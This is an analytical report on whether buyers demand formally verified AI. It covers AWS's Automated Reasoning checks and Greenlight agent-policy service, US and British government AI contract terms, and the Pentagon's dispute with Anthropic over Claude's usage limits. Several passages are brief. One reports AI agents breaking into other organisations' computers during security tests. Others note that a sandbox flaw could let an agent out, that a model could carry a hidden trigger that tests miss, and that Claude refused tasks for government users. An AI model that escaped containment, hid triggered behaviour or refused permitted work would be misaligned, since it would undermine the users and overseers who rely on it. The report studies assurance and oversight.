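The company uploads the document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. Let s be the months of service, n the days of notice, and e whether the employee is eligible. The rule should be

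e is true exactly when s ≥ 12 and n ≥ 30.

Someone at the company can then review the rule for mistakes, because even a small one changes what the solver can catch. If the model had written only "if s ≥ 12 and n ≥ 30, then e is true", the rule would leave open whether employees with shorter service are eligible, so the solver could not reject a claim that someone with three months' service was eligible.

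AWS's engineers describe this process in Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which is a lot to read. Reviewers can also test the rules on sample questions, and the solver can generate test cases. In June 2026 AWS added a tool that automatically changes the rules to pass the customer's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This saves work, but rules that pass a limited set of tests may still differ from the document.

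When an employee asks the chatbot about leave, language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim. The solver works out whether the claim must be true, must be false or could be either.

| Chatbot's answer | Premises | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 18 months' service and 45 days' notice, you can take leave | s = 18, n = 45 | e is true | Valid |
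| With 8 months' service and 45 days' notice, you can take leave | s = 8, n = 45 | e is true | Invalid |
| With 18 months' service, you can take leave | s = 18 | e is true | Satisfiable (could be true or false) |

The solver rejects the second answer because 8 is less than 12. For the third, it gives the chatbot one case in which the answer is true, such as 45 days' notice, and one in which it is false, such as 10 days' notice. The chatbot can then add the missing condition. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product only reports its findings, and the customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

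A solver can find combinations that a language model overlooks. An and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75, so two Claude models agreed with a chatbot that she could not afford it. But the park also sells credits for less than their face value to visitors who accept a smaller discount. The solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 would bring her total to about $35.34.

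The solver can't detect a mistake in the translation. Suppose an employee joined 14 months ago, spent four of those months on unpaid leave and will give 45 days' notice. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she can take leave. Unpaid months don't count as service, so the correct translation is s = 10, which would make the answer invalid. If the translating model doesn't subtract the unpaid leave and writes s = 14, the solver correctly proves that someone with 14 months' service is eligible, and the wrong answer passes.

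To catch such errors, three language models translate each answer separately and the solver compares the results. By default all three must agree, so a single model that wrote s = 10 would stop the answer. But if all three left out the unpaid leave, the answer would pass with the highest confidence score.

### What "up to 99%" means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims up to 99 per cent accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' main test, the product recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers, although a customer could easily take AWS's claim to mean that it recognises 99.

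The test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. AWS's researchers made incorrect versions by removing necessary conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory answers. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The correct response was to approve the answer in 1,131 of these and withhold approval in the other 558.

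| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Approvals given wrongly (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency between a model's answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

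An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4 per cent.

A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure, and An and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards abstention. They therefore also report recall, the share of correct answers approved, which was 14.9 per cent (169 of 1,131). Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42 per cent.

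AWS announced the 99 per cent figure before publishing the paper and did not define it in the announcement, so the figure may come from a different test. In the main test, however, the product reached 99 per cent only on soundness.

An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a person. This is reasonable if the company has people to handle the referrals. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers and 9,500 were correct, the checks would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, at the rates in the test. The company would be much safer than if it showed customers all 500 wrong answers, but it would still have to handle almost 8,600 answers some other way.

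The solver did less well in the test than the soundness figures suggest. With a single translation, nearly 8 per cent of the product's approvals were wrong, about the same as for the three language-model judges. Requiring three translations to agree lowered this to 5.6 per cent, but also eliminated almost half of the product's correct approvals. Much of the improvement therefore came from withholding approval whenever the translations differed.

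Writing the rules down clearly may also provide some of the benefit, even without a solver. In another experiment, An and colleagues gave the language-model judges Amazon's extracted rules instead of the original document. The judges' soundness rose from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent, but their recall fell from 29 to about 25 per cent.

The main test used rules that nobody had reviewed, and careful review seems to help. AWS's researchers spent several hours refining the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, then tested the checker on 62 answers. Recall rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the answers should have failed, and a checker that misses one bad answer in ten would still catch all 18 about 15 per cent of the time. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the rest may have influenced the refinement.

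Chatbots can use the solver's explanations to improve their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. But each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and AWS charges for every validation request, including those that end in an ambiguous result. An answer revised three times can therefore require four paid checks.

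These are Amazon's measurements of its own product, and its modified test set is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly. An and colleagues also warn that their artificial errors may not resemble those language models make in practice. An independent test on a company's real chatbot logs would be more useful to a buyer than a slightly higher soundness figure.

AWS claims in an article for start-ups that the product "never asserts something it cannot prove". This could mislead customers even if it is true of the solver, because the solver may have had a proof for each of the ten wrong approvals in the test.

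### What a valid answer can still get wrong

The checks prove nothing about the language model that wrote the answer, so a company can replace that model without redoing a proof. The company must still update the rules when its policy changes, and changing the translation models could affect how often the checks are wrong.

The checks also do not establish that the policy is lawful or that the user's facts are true. If a new law gave employees parental leave from their first day, the solver would keep rejecting legally correct answers until someone updated the policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* nevertheless promises "provably truthful responses". AWS's technical documentation is more careful, giving the example of a student who says she can submit homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. The checks might mark this as valid if the rules have no variable for whether the note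 is fake.

The documentation also warns that the checks do not protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The checks examine whatever text the customer's software sends them, even if an attacker has manipulated it.

A true answer can also mislead. The chatbot might tell an employee, "You can take leave once you have two years' service and give 30 days' notice." This follows from the 12-month rule, so the solver should approve it, but someone with 18 months' service would probably conclude that she has to wait. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that systems of this kind structurally fail to catch such answers, because people draw conclusions that strict logic does not support. They recommend using language models to look for misleading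 implications after the solver has finished. They did not test Amazon's product.

### Greenlight and the actions of agents

An AI agent can do more harm than a chatbot that gives an employee the wrong answer, because it can also book her leave, change her pay and email her manager. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a separate service that checks what agents do. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight compares each tool call (a request an agent makes to another program) with rules the customer has approved, and blocks calls that break them.

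Suppose an airline's AI agent may refund up to $500 without a manager's approval. To issue a refund, the agent sends a tool call such as refund(booking = 812, amount = 900). The amount is already a number in a labelled field, so software can compare it with the limit without using a language model to interpret prose. This avoids much of the translation problem when the call is checked. But language models still help draft the rules, and the agent can put false information in a field. If the rules allow refunds above $500 after a death in the family, an agent that wrongly records a bereavement would pass the check.

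Enforcement happens outside the agent, so an agent can't get around a rule by ignoring its instructions. Greenlight also denies access to tools and network destinations unless the customer allows them. A flaw in the sandbox that enforces the rules could still let an agent out, even if the solver had proved that the rules left no forbidden route open.

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports how AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained the need for Greenlight. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 per cent of steps has only about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If errors are independent, the exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Greenlight would not raise that chance to 100 per cent, because rules can prevent only the errors they describe. A rule about refunds, for example, would not stop an agent from booking an allowed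 flight on the wrong day.

According to ITWeb, Garman also claimed that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation. Buyers should rely instead on the more cautious description that another AWS executive gave in an interview reported in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026). He said that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

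### Customers named by AWS

The most detailed list of organisations using Automated Reasoning checks comes from AWS itself. Its article *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, reposted by HKU SPACE, lists three, one of which is part of Amazon.

Amazon Logistics uses the checks to compare proposals for electric-vehicle chargers with regulations and technical specifications. AWS says this cut an engineer's review from about eight hours to minutes, and that the engineer still makes the decision. AWS also says the carmaker Lucid Motors now produces financial forecasts in less than a minute instead of weeks. Most of that saving presumably comes from the forecasting software, since the checks only test whether the results obey certain financial rules.

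The third user, First Education & Technology Group, runs an AI tutoring system. The consultancy PwC turned an education-safety framework into ten logical rules, and the system checks every answer against them before a student sees it. AWS says education regulators require the kind of provable evidence these checks produce. Such a requirement would be important evidence of demand, but the article cites no rule that demands proof. Regulators may only want evidence of compliance, which a company could also provide with tests and records.

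PwC worked on both outside projects and was AWS's launch collaborator. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) quotes a PwC executive calling the product a "breakthrough in responsible AI". PwC sells projects built on the product, so its praise is weak evidence of what customers would pay for without a consultant's recommendation. None of these accounts gives the number of paying customers or what they spend.

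The two outside examples suggest that companies will use a formal-methods product when someone else has built it and they can describe their rules in ordinary language. AWS paid for the solver and the translation system, and can spread that expense over all its customers. The users mostly report saving time on reviews, the same benefit Bridgewater described when it adopted Zelkova.

Greenlight had only prospective users at its launch. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reason for each decision. Delta Air Lines plans to check that agents follow its policies. ITWeb lists more than a dozen companies "looking to use" the service. Several, including Accenture, PwC and Salesforce, sell services or software to other businesses, so their interest partly reflects what they expect their own customers to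 want.

### Similar products

AWS said in 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider to put automated reasoning into its generative AI services. That claim doesn't rule out smaller companies having done so earlier. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* (2024), Leonid Feinberg, co-founder of the AI company Verax AI, said that Guardrails AI and Nvidia NeMo had already done something similar. Both let developers put programmed checks around a language model, but such checks don't necessarily prove that an answer follows from a policy. Feinberg also had a commercial reason to play down AWS's product.

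In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Byron Cook of AWS named the start-ups Atalanta, Axiom Math, Harmonic and Leibnitz as developers of tools that combine language models with formal logic. This broad category includes software for proving mathematical theorems, so the start-ups may not be direct competitors in checking company policies.

Peter van der Putten of Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems told ITPro that the checks could be useful in narrow areas with known rules, but would not solve the general problem of made-up answers. He also asked why a company would not just give the chatbot the rules. A separate check can catch a chatbot that has the rules but misapplies them, as the Claude models did with the park's prices. An auditor may also want a record that does not come from the model being audited.

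### What companies ask of AI suppliers

Companies that use AI agents mostly want to control what the agents can do and see what they have done. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, says AWS customers keep asking about both. They also ask how Amazon tests its own systems and what it does when something goes wrong. Schmidt speaks for a supplier that sells such controls, but companies' own behaviour broadly fits his account.

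MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta's AI agents work under human supervision and that the airline built its own switch to cut off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. It also reports that Cox Automotive paused its wider AI rollout to build identity controls and guardrails. Both companies spent their own money on assurance, and Cox also accepted a delay, which is better evidence of demand than a statement of interest. But the money went to permissions, monitoring and a way to stop agents, none of which requires a formal proof.

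Delta also helped AWS develop Greenlight, so it wanted formal checking enough to commit its engineers' time. It is the closest of these companies to the technically able buyer that advocates of verified AI hope for. Once Greenlight leaves preview, it will be clearer whether Delta will pay for the service and remove some of its human supervision as a result.

Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) cites a SAP LeanIX survey in which 98 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents or planned to. Only 17 per cent could see how well their agents performed and whether they followed the rules, and 48 per cent had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing them. SAP LeanIX sells software for tracking a company's technology, so it benefits from reporting such gaps. If the figures are roughly right, most companies need an inventory of their agents and someone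 in charge of them before they can write a specification for a proof.

The same article gives a commercial reason for more formal checking. AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, says that companies uncertain about their agents keep employees to approve and verify the agents' actions, so automation saves less labour than intended. A company that pays ten people to approve refunds might pay for a verified limit that let it employ only two. It would compare the price with the eight salaries saved, and would not need to value a proof for its own sake.

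Some buyers may want evidence from someone other than the supplier. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should think about independent assurance when one cloud provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls. A formal proof could help, because an outsider can check it without trusting the company that produced it. But van der Hout spoke of ways to test whether the controls work, which an audit or a simulated attack would also do. She added that large companies run agents on several clouds and need to govern them together. A proof about one provider's rules would not allow that.

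In these accounts, companies ask for control, records, testing and a way to stop an agent, much like the audit rights and liability clauses that lawyers recommend to banks. None of the accounts describes a company refusing to buy an AI product because it lacked a formal proof. Companies could still be demanding proof in private contracts, where a technically able buyer would be most likely to ask for it.

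In July 2026, news emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Greenlight, which blocks unapproved network access by default, appeared about four months later. The break-ins may have made customers more interested in such a product, but AWS had started building it about a year before they happened. White says that Greenlight took 18 months to develop, which means work began around the middle of 2025.

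## What American and British government contracts require of AI

Most private contracts for AI are secret, but governments publish many of their terms, so outsiders can check whether public buyers demand proof. The main American terms published between December 2025 and October 2026 don't demand it. They require suppliers to hand over documents, report changes and answer complaints, and some let the government run its own tests. Britain's Ministry of Defence wants a reasoned argument that equipment is safe. A supplier can include a proof in that argument, but someone in government has to be able to judge it.

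### Truthful and neutral models for federal agencies

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". That December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model.

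The first principle, "truth-seeking", means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", means the model does not slant its answers towards an ideology and its developers have not intentionally built in partisan judgments.

Agencies must ask the supplier for four things: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way to report bad answers, which can be just an email inbox. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about the model's standing instructions and filters, or request the results of the supplier's own bias tests. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

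One kind of bias test uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask for a speech for a tax cut and another for a tax rise, then compare their quality and count the refusals. Under M-26-04, the supplier can choose the prompts, run the test and report the score. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only where practicable.

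Nobody could prove that a model obeys these principles as written. To prove truthfulness, an engineer would need a formal definition of the true answer to every question, and people would dispute much of it. The ban on intentional partisanship concerns the developers' intent, which a proof about the model's arithmetic can't establish. An agency could require something narrower, such as giving the same tax deadline whichever party the user supports, but even this would be very hard to prove for a large model.

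A supplier can still lose its contract if it refuses to correct a violation of the principles, because Vought told agencies to make the requirements material to payment. But M-26-04 lasts only two years, expiring in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The hypothetical supplier that spent $20 million on a first proof was counting on four years of sales.

Agencies also spend little on some of these purchases. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes an official of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, saying that agencies could license leading models for $1 or less. Forty-three agencies had signed up. AI companies presumably accept such prices because they hope for larger contracts later. An agency paying a dollar can't expect an expensive proof in return, but it could make one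 a condition of the larger contract.

### How the GSA clause became weaker

The GSA has been writing its own standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft, dated 6 March 2026, would have allowed only "American AI Systems" and barred suppliers from refusing a task because of company policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that suppliers would have had to license their systems irrevocably for any lawful government purpose.

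After a second draft in June and two rounds of comments, the GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The GSA used a "class deviation", an exception to its normal regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Before the clause can become a permanent regulation, the GSA must hold another public comment period.

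According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June version would have required suppliers to ensure that a model was truthful and neutral, while the final rule requires them to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure it for accuracy and objectivity. A model's inventing a court case is therefore no longer enough to show a breach. The agency would have to argue that the supplier didn't try hard enough, and the supplier could defend itself with records of how it trained and tested the model.

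In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She thinks it reflects how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. Suppliers also helped to weaken requirements in the Orange Book years, but Honeywell had shown that a company could build an A1 system at great expense. Nobody knows how to build a language model that is always truthful, so the GSA gave up little that any supplier could have delivered when it dropped the stronger promise.

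The US General Services Administration (GSA) relies on its ability to monitor a model and stop using it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend a model at any time. A supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. It must also give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

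If a system retrieves documents or takes several steps to reach an answer, the agency must be able to see a summary of the steps the system records. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An auditor could therefore learn which files an AI agent opened before it recommended rejecting a grant application, but not necessarily why it did so.

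Engineers could prove that a supplier meets one of the clause's requirements, which is to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. Formally, this might mean that if two runs of the service differ only in the agency's data, every other customer receives exactly the same answers in both. The Keystone project in Britain is trying to prove related guarantees for inference software.

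The clause does not require a proof that customers are kept separate. It generally allows suppliers to process government data on agreed premises or on services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP relies mainly on assessors checking a list of security controls. A supplier can show that its subcontractors can protect the data by using their signed statements and existing audits or certificates. A company with such a proof would have better evidence than its rivals but would still need the same authorisation.

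### Contract templates at the Pentagon

M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for carrying out the memorandum. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes three: a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, wording for solicitations, and wording for the contract.

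MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model appears to have violated the principles. For example, if an analyst found that a model gave a one-sided summary of an election dispute, the contracting officer would send a notice, and the company could defend the answer or offer a remedy. If the company then refused to take the required corrective action, the Pentagon could treat the refusal as a breach of a material term.

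Officials may adapt the templates' wording to the risk and complexity of each purchase. This makes sense, since a tool for summarising maintenance manuals and one for briefing commanders need different scrutiny, but it means a supplier can't tell from the templates how much evidence its next customer will demand.

### A security framework that does not exist yet

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 may offer more to companies that sell proofs, because it covers security rather than opinion. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for protecting the AI it acquires, including source code and model weights. The framework must address poisoned training data, tampering and accidental exposure of data, and set the strictest rules for the most capable systems.

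The Pentagon then has to write the framework into its procurement regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. Congress required a status report by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the work. In May, National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) described the framework as still under construction. CMMC took about six years from the first law to the final rules. At that pace, the AI requirements would arrive around the end of 2031.

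Section 1513 would create a market for verified software around models if the Pentagon named specific properties, such as that no process outside a sealed zone can read the weights, and accepted machine-checked proofs of them. But audits fit the Pentagon's instructions more easily than proofs do, because Congress told it to extend existing schemes, which mostly involve checking a contractor's controls, and to weigh the benefits of new rules against how much they would slow AI down.

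### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon is also trying to do its own testing of AI. Early in 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks under the name "Mystic Depot". ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the harness would connect to different suppliers' models, run the government's benchmarks on them and produce reports. It would also simulate attacks and test AI agents. Proposals were due by 24 March.

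The companies must offer a method for writing benchmarks at every level from unclassified to top secret. An official might start from a capability, such as working out a convoy's destination from field reports, then break it into measurable tasks, write realistic scenarios, decide how to score the answers and test openly available models as a baseline. The Pentagon also wants to measure whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone, and to make the benchmarks hard for suppliers to game.

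An official writing a benchmark has to decide what counts as a correct report about the convoy, just as one writing a specification does. Mystic Depot could so train people the Pentagon would need if it ever wanted to buy proofs. The Pentagon could also stop relying on suppliers' scores.

### A signature that agencies no longer have to collect

The US government has already tried requiring evidence about how suppliers write ordinary software. After Russian hackers reached federal agencies through an update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden issued an order on cybersecurity in May 2021. The rules that followed required a senior officer of each supplier to sign a form stating that the company used certain secure practices, such as protecting the computers it builds software on and checking its code for vulnerabilities. Agencies began collecting forms for critical software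 in June 2024 and for other software that September.

A company that could not sign the form could list the requirements it did not meet and its plan for meeting them, and an agency could then ask OMB for permission to keep using the product. The form mainly changed who was responsible, because an executive signed the claim and a false claim could bring legal penalties. But agencies normally received the signed statement without the supporting evidence.

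In January 2025 Biden ordered that suppliers also submit evidence for the government to check. Trump dropped that plan in June. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the original mandate in memorandum M-26-05, which criticised it as unproven and burdensome. Each agency may now decide whether to use the form. The requirement had lasted about nineteen months from the first deadline. That was enough time to collect signatures, but much too little for a company to recoup an investment in proof.

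False statements remain risky for suppliers even without the form. National Law Review warns that a defence contractor may face a claim for defrauding the government if it exaggerates its model's accuracy or implies that the model was validated in conditions where it wasn't. A supplier that called a product "verified" on the basis of a partial proof, as happened with the VIPER microprocessor, could face a similar claim.

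The American requirements can be sorted by the evidence they call for.

| Requirement | Main evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Software form, mandatory until January 2026 | Signed statement | Supplier |
| M-26-04 | Documents, sometimes with test results | Supplier |
| GSA clause on accuracy | Records of reasonable efforts, and optional tests | Supplier and government |
| GSA clause on data protection | Security authorisation, audits and signed statements | Assessors and suppliers |
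| Pentagon templates | Documents and replies to complaints | Supplier |
| Section 1513 | Undecided, probably audits | Undecided |
| Mystic Depot | Benchmark results | Government |

None of them requires a proof, or excuses a supplier from another check if it has one.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon fought hard for a contract term on what it could do with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

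American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the policy by technical means. With these restrictions in place, the government gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance.

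In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months.

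On 9 January 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

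After Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies on the 27th to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure, but added that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any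 other "black box" model.

The other designation rests on a 2018 federal supply chain law that covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September the court upheld it 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

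Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Contractors still have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon unless the full court intervenes.

The Pentagon argues that it can't rely in battle on a product whose maker decides which lawful tasks it will perform. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The court pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. There is also a democratic argument that elected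 governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights within the law.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. It said the two limits came from its knowledge of how its models fail. The best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

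### What the Pentagon wanted to be sure of

The two courts emphasised different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once the Pentagon was running it, while Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic had trained into the model beforehand. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that his court also relied on Anthropic's ability, in theory, to change the model through updates.

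Engineers could use formal verification to prove that the Pentagon's servers run only a model file that its officials have approved, and that nobody outside can replace it. That would have settled the government's early fear of a back door, which it later abandoned. It would not show what the approved model does when a commander gives it an unusual order. No existing method can prove that a large language model will obey every lawful instruction, so the Pentagon still had to decide whether it trusted the company.

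The reliability of autonomous weapons did not become the main issue, even though Amodei had told a customer that his product was not good enough for a use in which errors kill people. A buyer looking for assurance might have set a reliability standard and asked for evidence, but Hegseth pointed to competitors who had not raised the problem. However, the Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons, with its own testing and review, and may reasonably think that it should judge reliability rather than the supplier.

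The dispute also shows how much power a government buyer has. The government could keep Anthropic's products out of other companies' defence work as well as its own, and persuade an appeals court that refusing a contract term was a security risk. Yet it wanted Claude enough to keep negotiating after the designation, when an official wrote "we are very close here". It later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

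After the Washington ruling, whether a proof helps a company sell verified AI may depend on who wrote the specification. Suppose a supplier proves that its targeting software can never recommend a strike without a named officer's approval. If the Pentagon asked for that limit, the proof is evidence that the product works. If the supplier added the limit on its own initiative, the Pentagon could call it an unwanted restriction on a lawful use, and proof that nobody can bypass it would strengthen that objection.

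### British defence and the proposal to buy safety cases

The British Ministry of Defence's requirement for safety cases also applies to equipment that contains AI, so a company that puts a neural network in a drone already has to write one. This creates some demand for assurance of defence AI, though how much depends on whether officials reject weak safety cases.

British government departments may not have enough technical staff to assess the evidence AI suppliers give them. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee called on the Ministry of Defence to build up its expertise in AI. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. AI companies can usually pay people with these skills more than the civil service can.

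Nicolai proposes making safety cases part of AI procurement generally, in Britain and the United States. Suppliers would have to answer the question "How do you know that your system is safe enough?", and governments could ask it without changing their existing procurement frameworks. Suppliers could use proof in their answers, but not every contract would require it. The proposal is an untested sketch, written as a four-week project for a 2024 course in AI governance, where it won a prize.

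A council might want software to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefits. The supplier's main claim might be that no family will lose money through the model's error alone. The supplier could support this with a proof that the payment system never stops a benefit without an official's approval. A trial could measure how often officials notice that the model has flagged an honest family, and statistics could show whether it flags some groups more than others. The council would pay for one proof about the payment system, because proofs are most useful for ordinary software, and use tests for the rest.

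In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case contractors had produced for the Ministry of Defence, as it required, was riddled with errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI supplier could likewise meet a council's requirement with a long, confidently worded but flawed report if no one at the council is able to challenge it.

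### What buyers can learn from tests

Governments now want assurance about things that behavioural tests can't establish. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden traits applies to the neutrality principle and to Katsas's fear of a weapon that won't fire. Suppose a model refuses to plan an attack only when the prompt mentions a particular island. Testers could run a million prompts without finding the refusal if none of them mentioned the island.

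Tests are much better at measuring ordinary errors. If a model fails on a proportion p of prompts, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 passes in a row, an agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than one prompt in a thousand, provided its staff ask the same sort of questions as the testers did. An agency whose staff ask 100,000 questions a day might still get up to 100 bad answers in that time.

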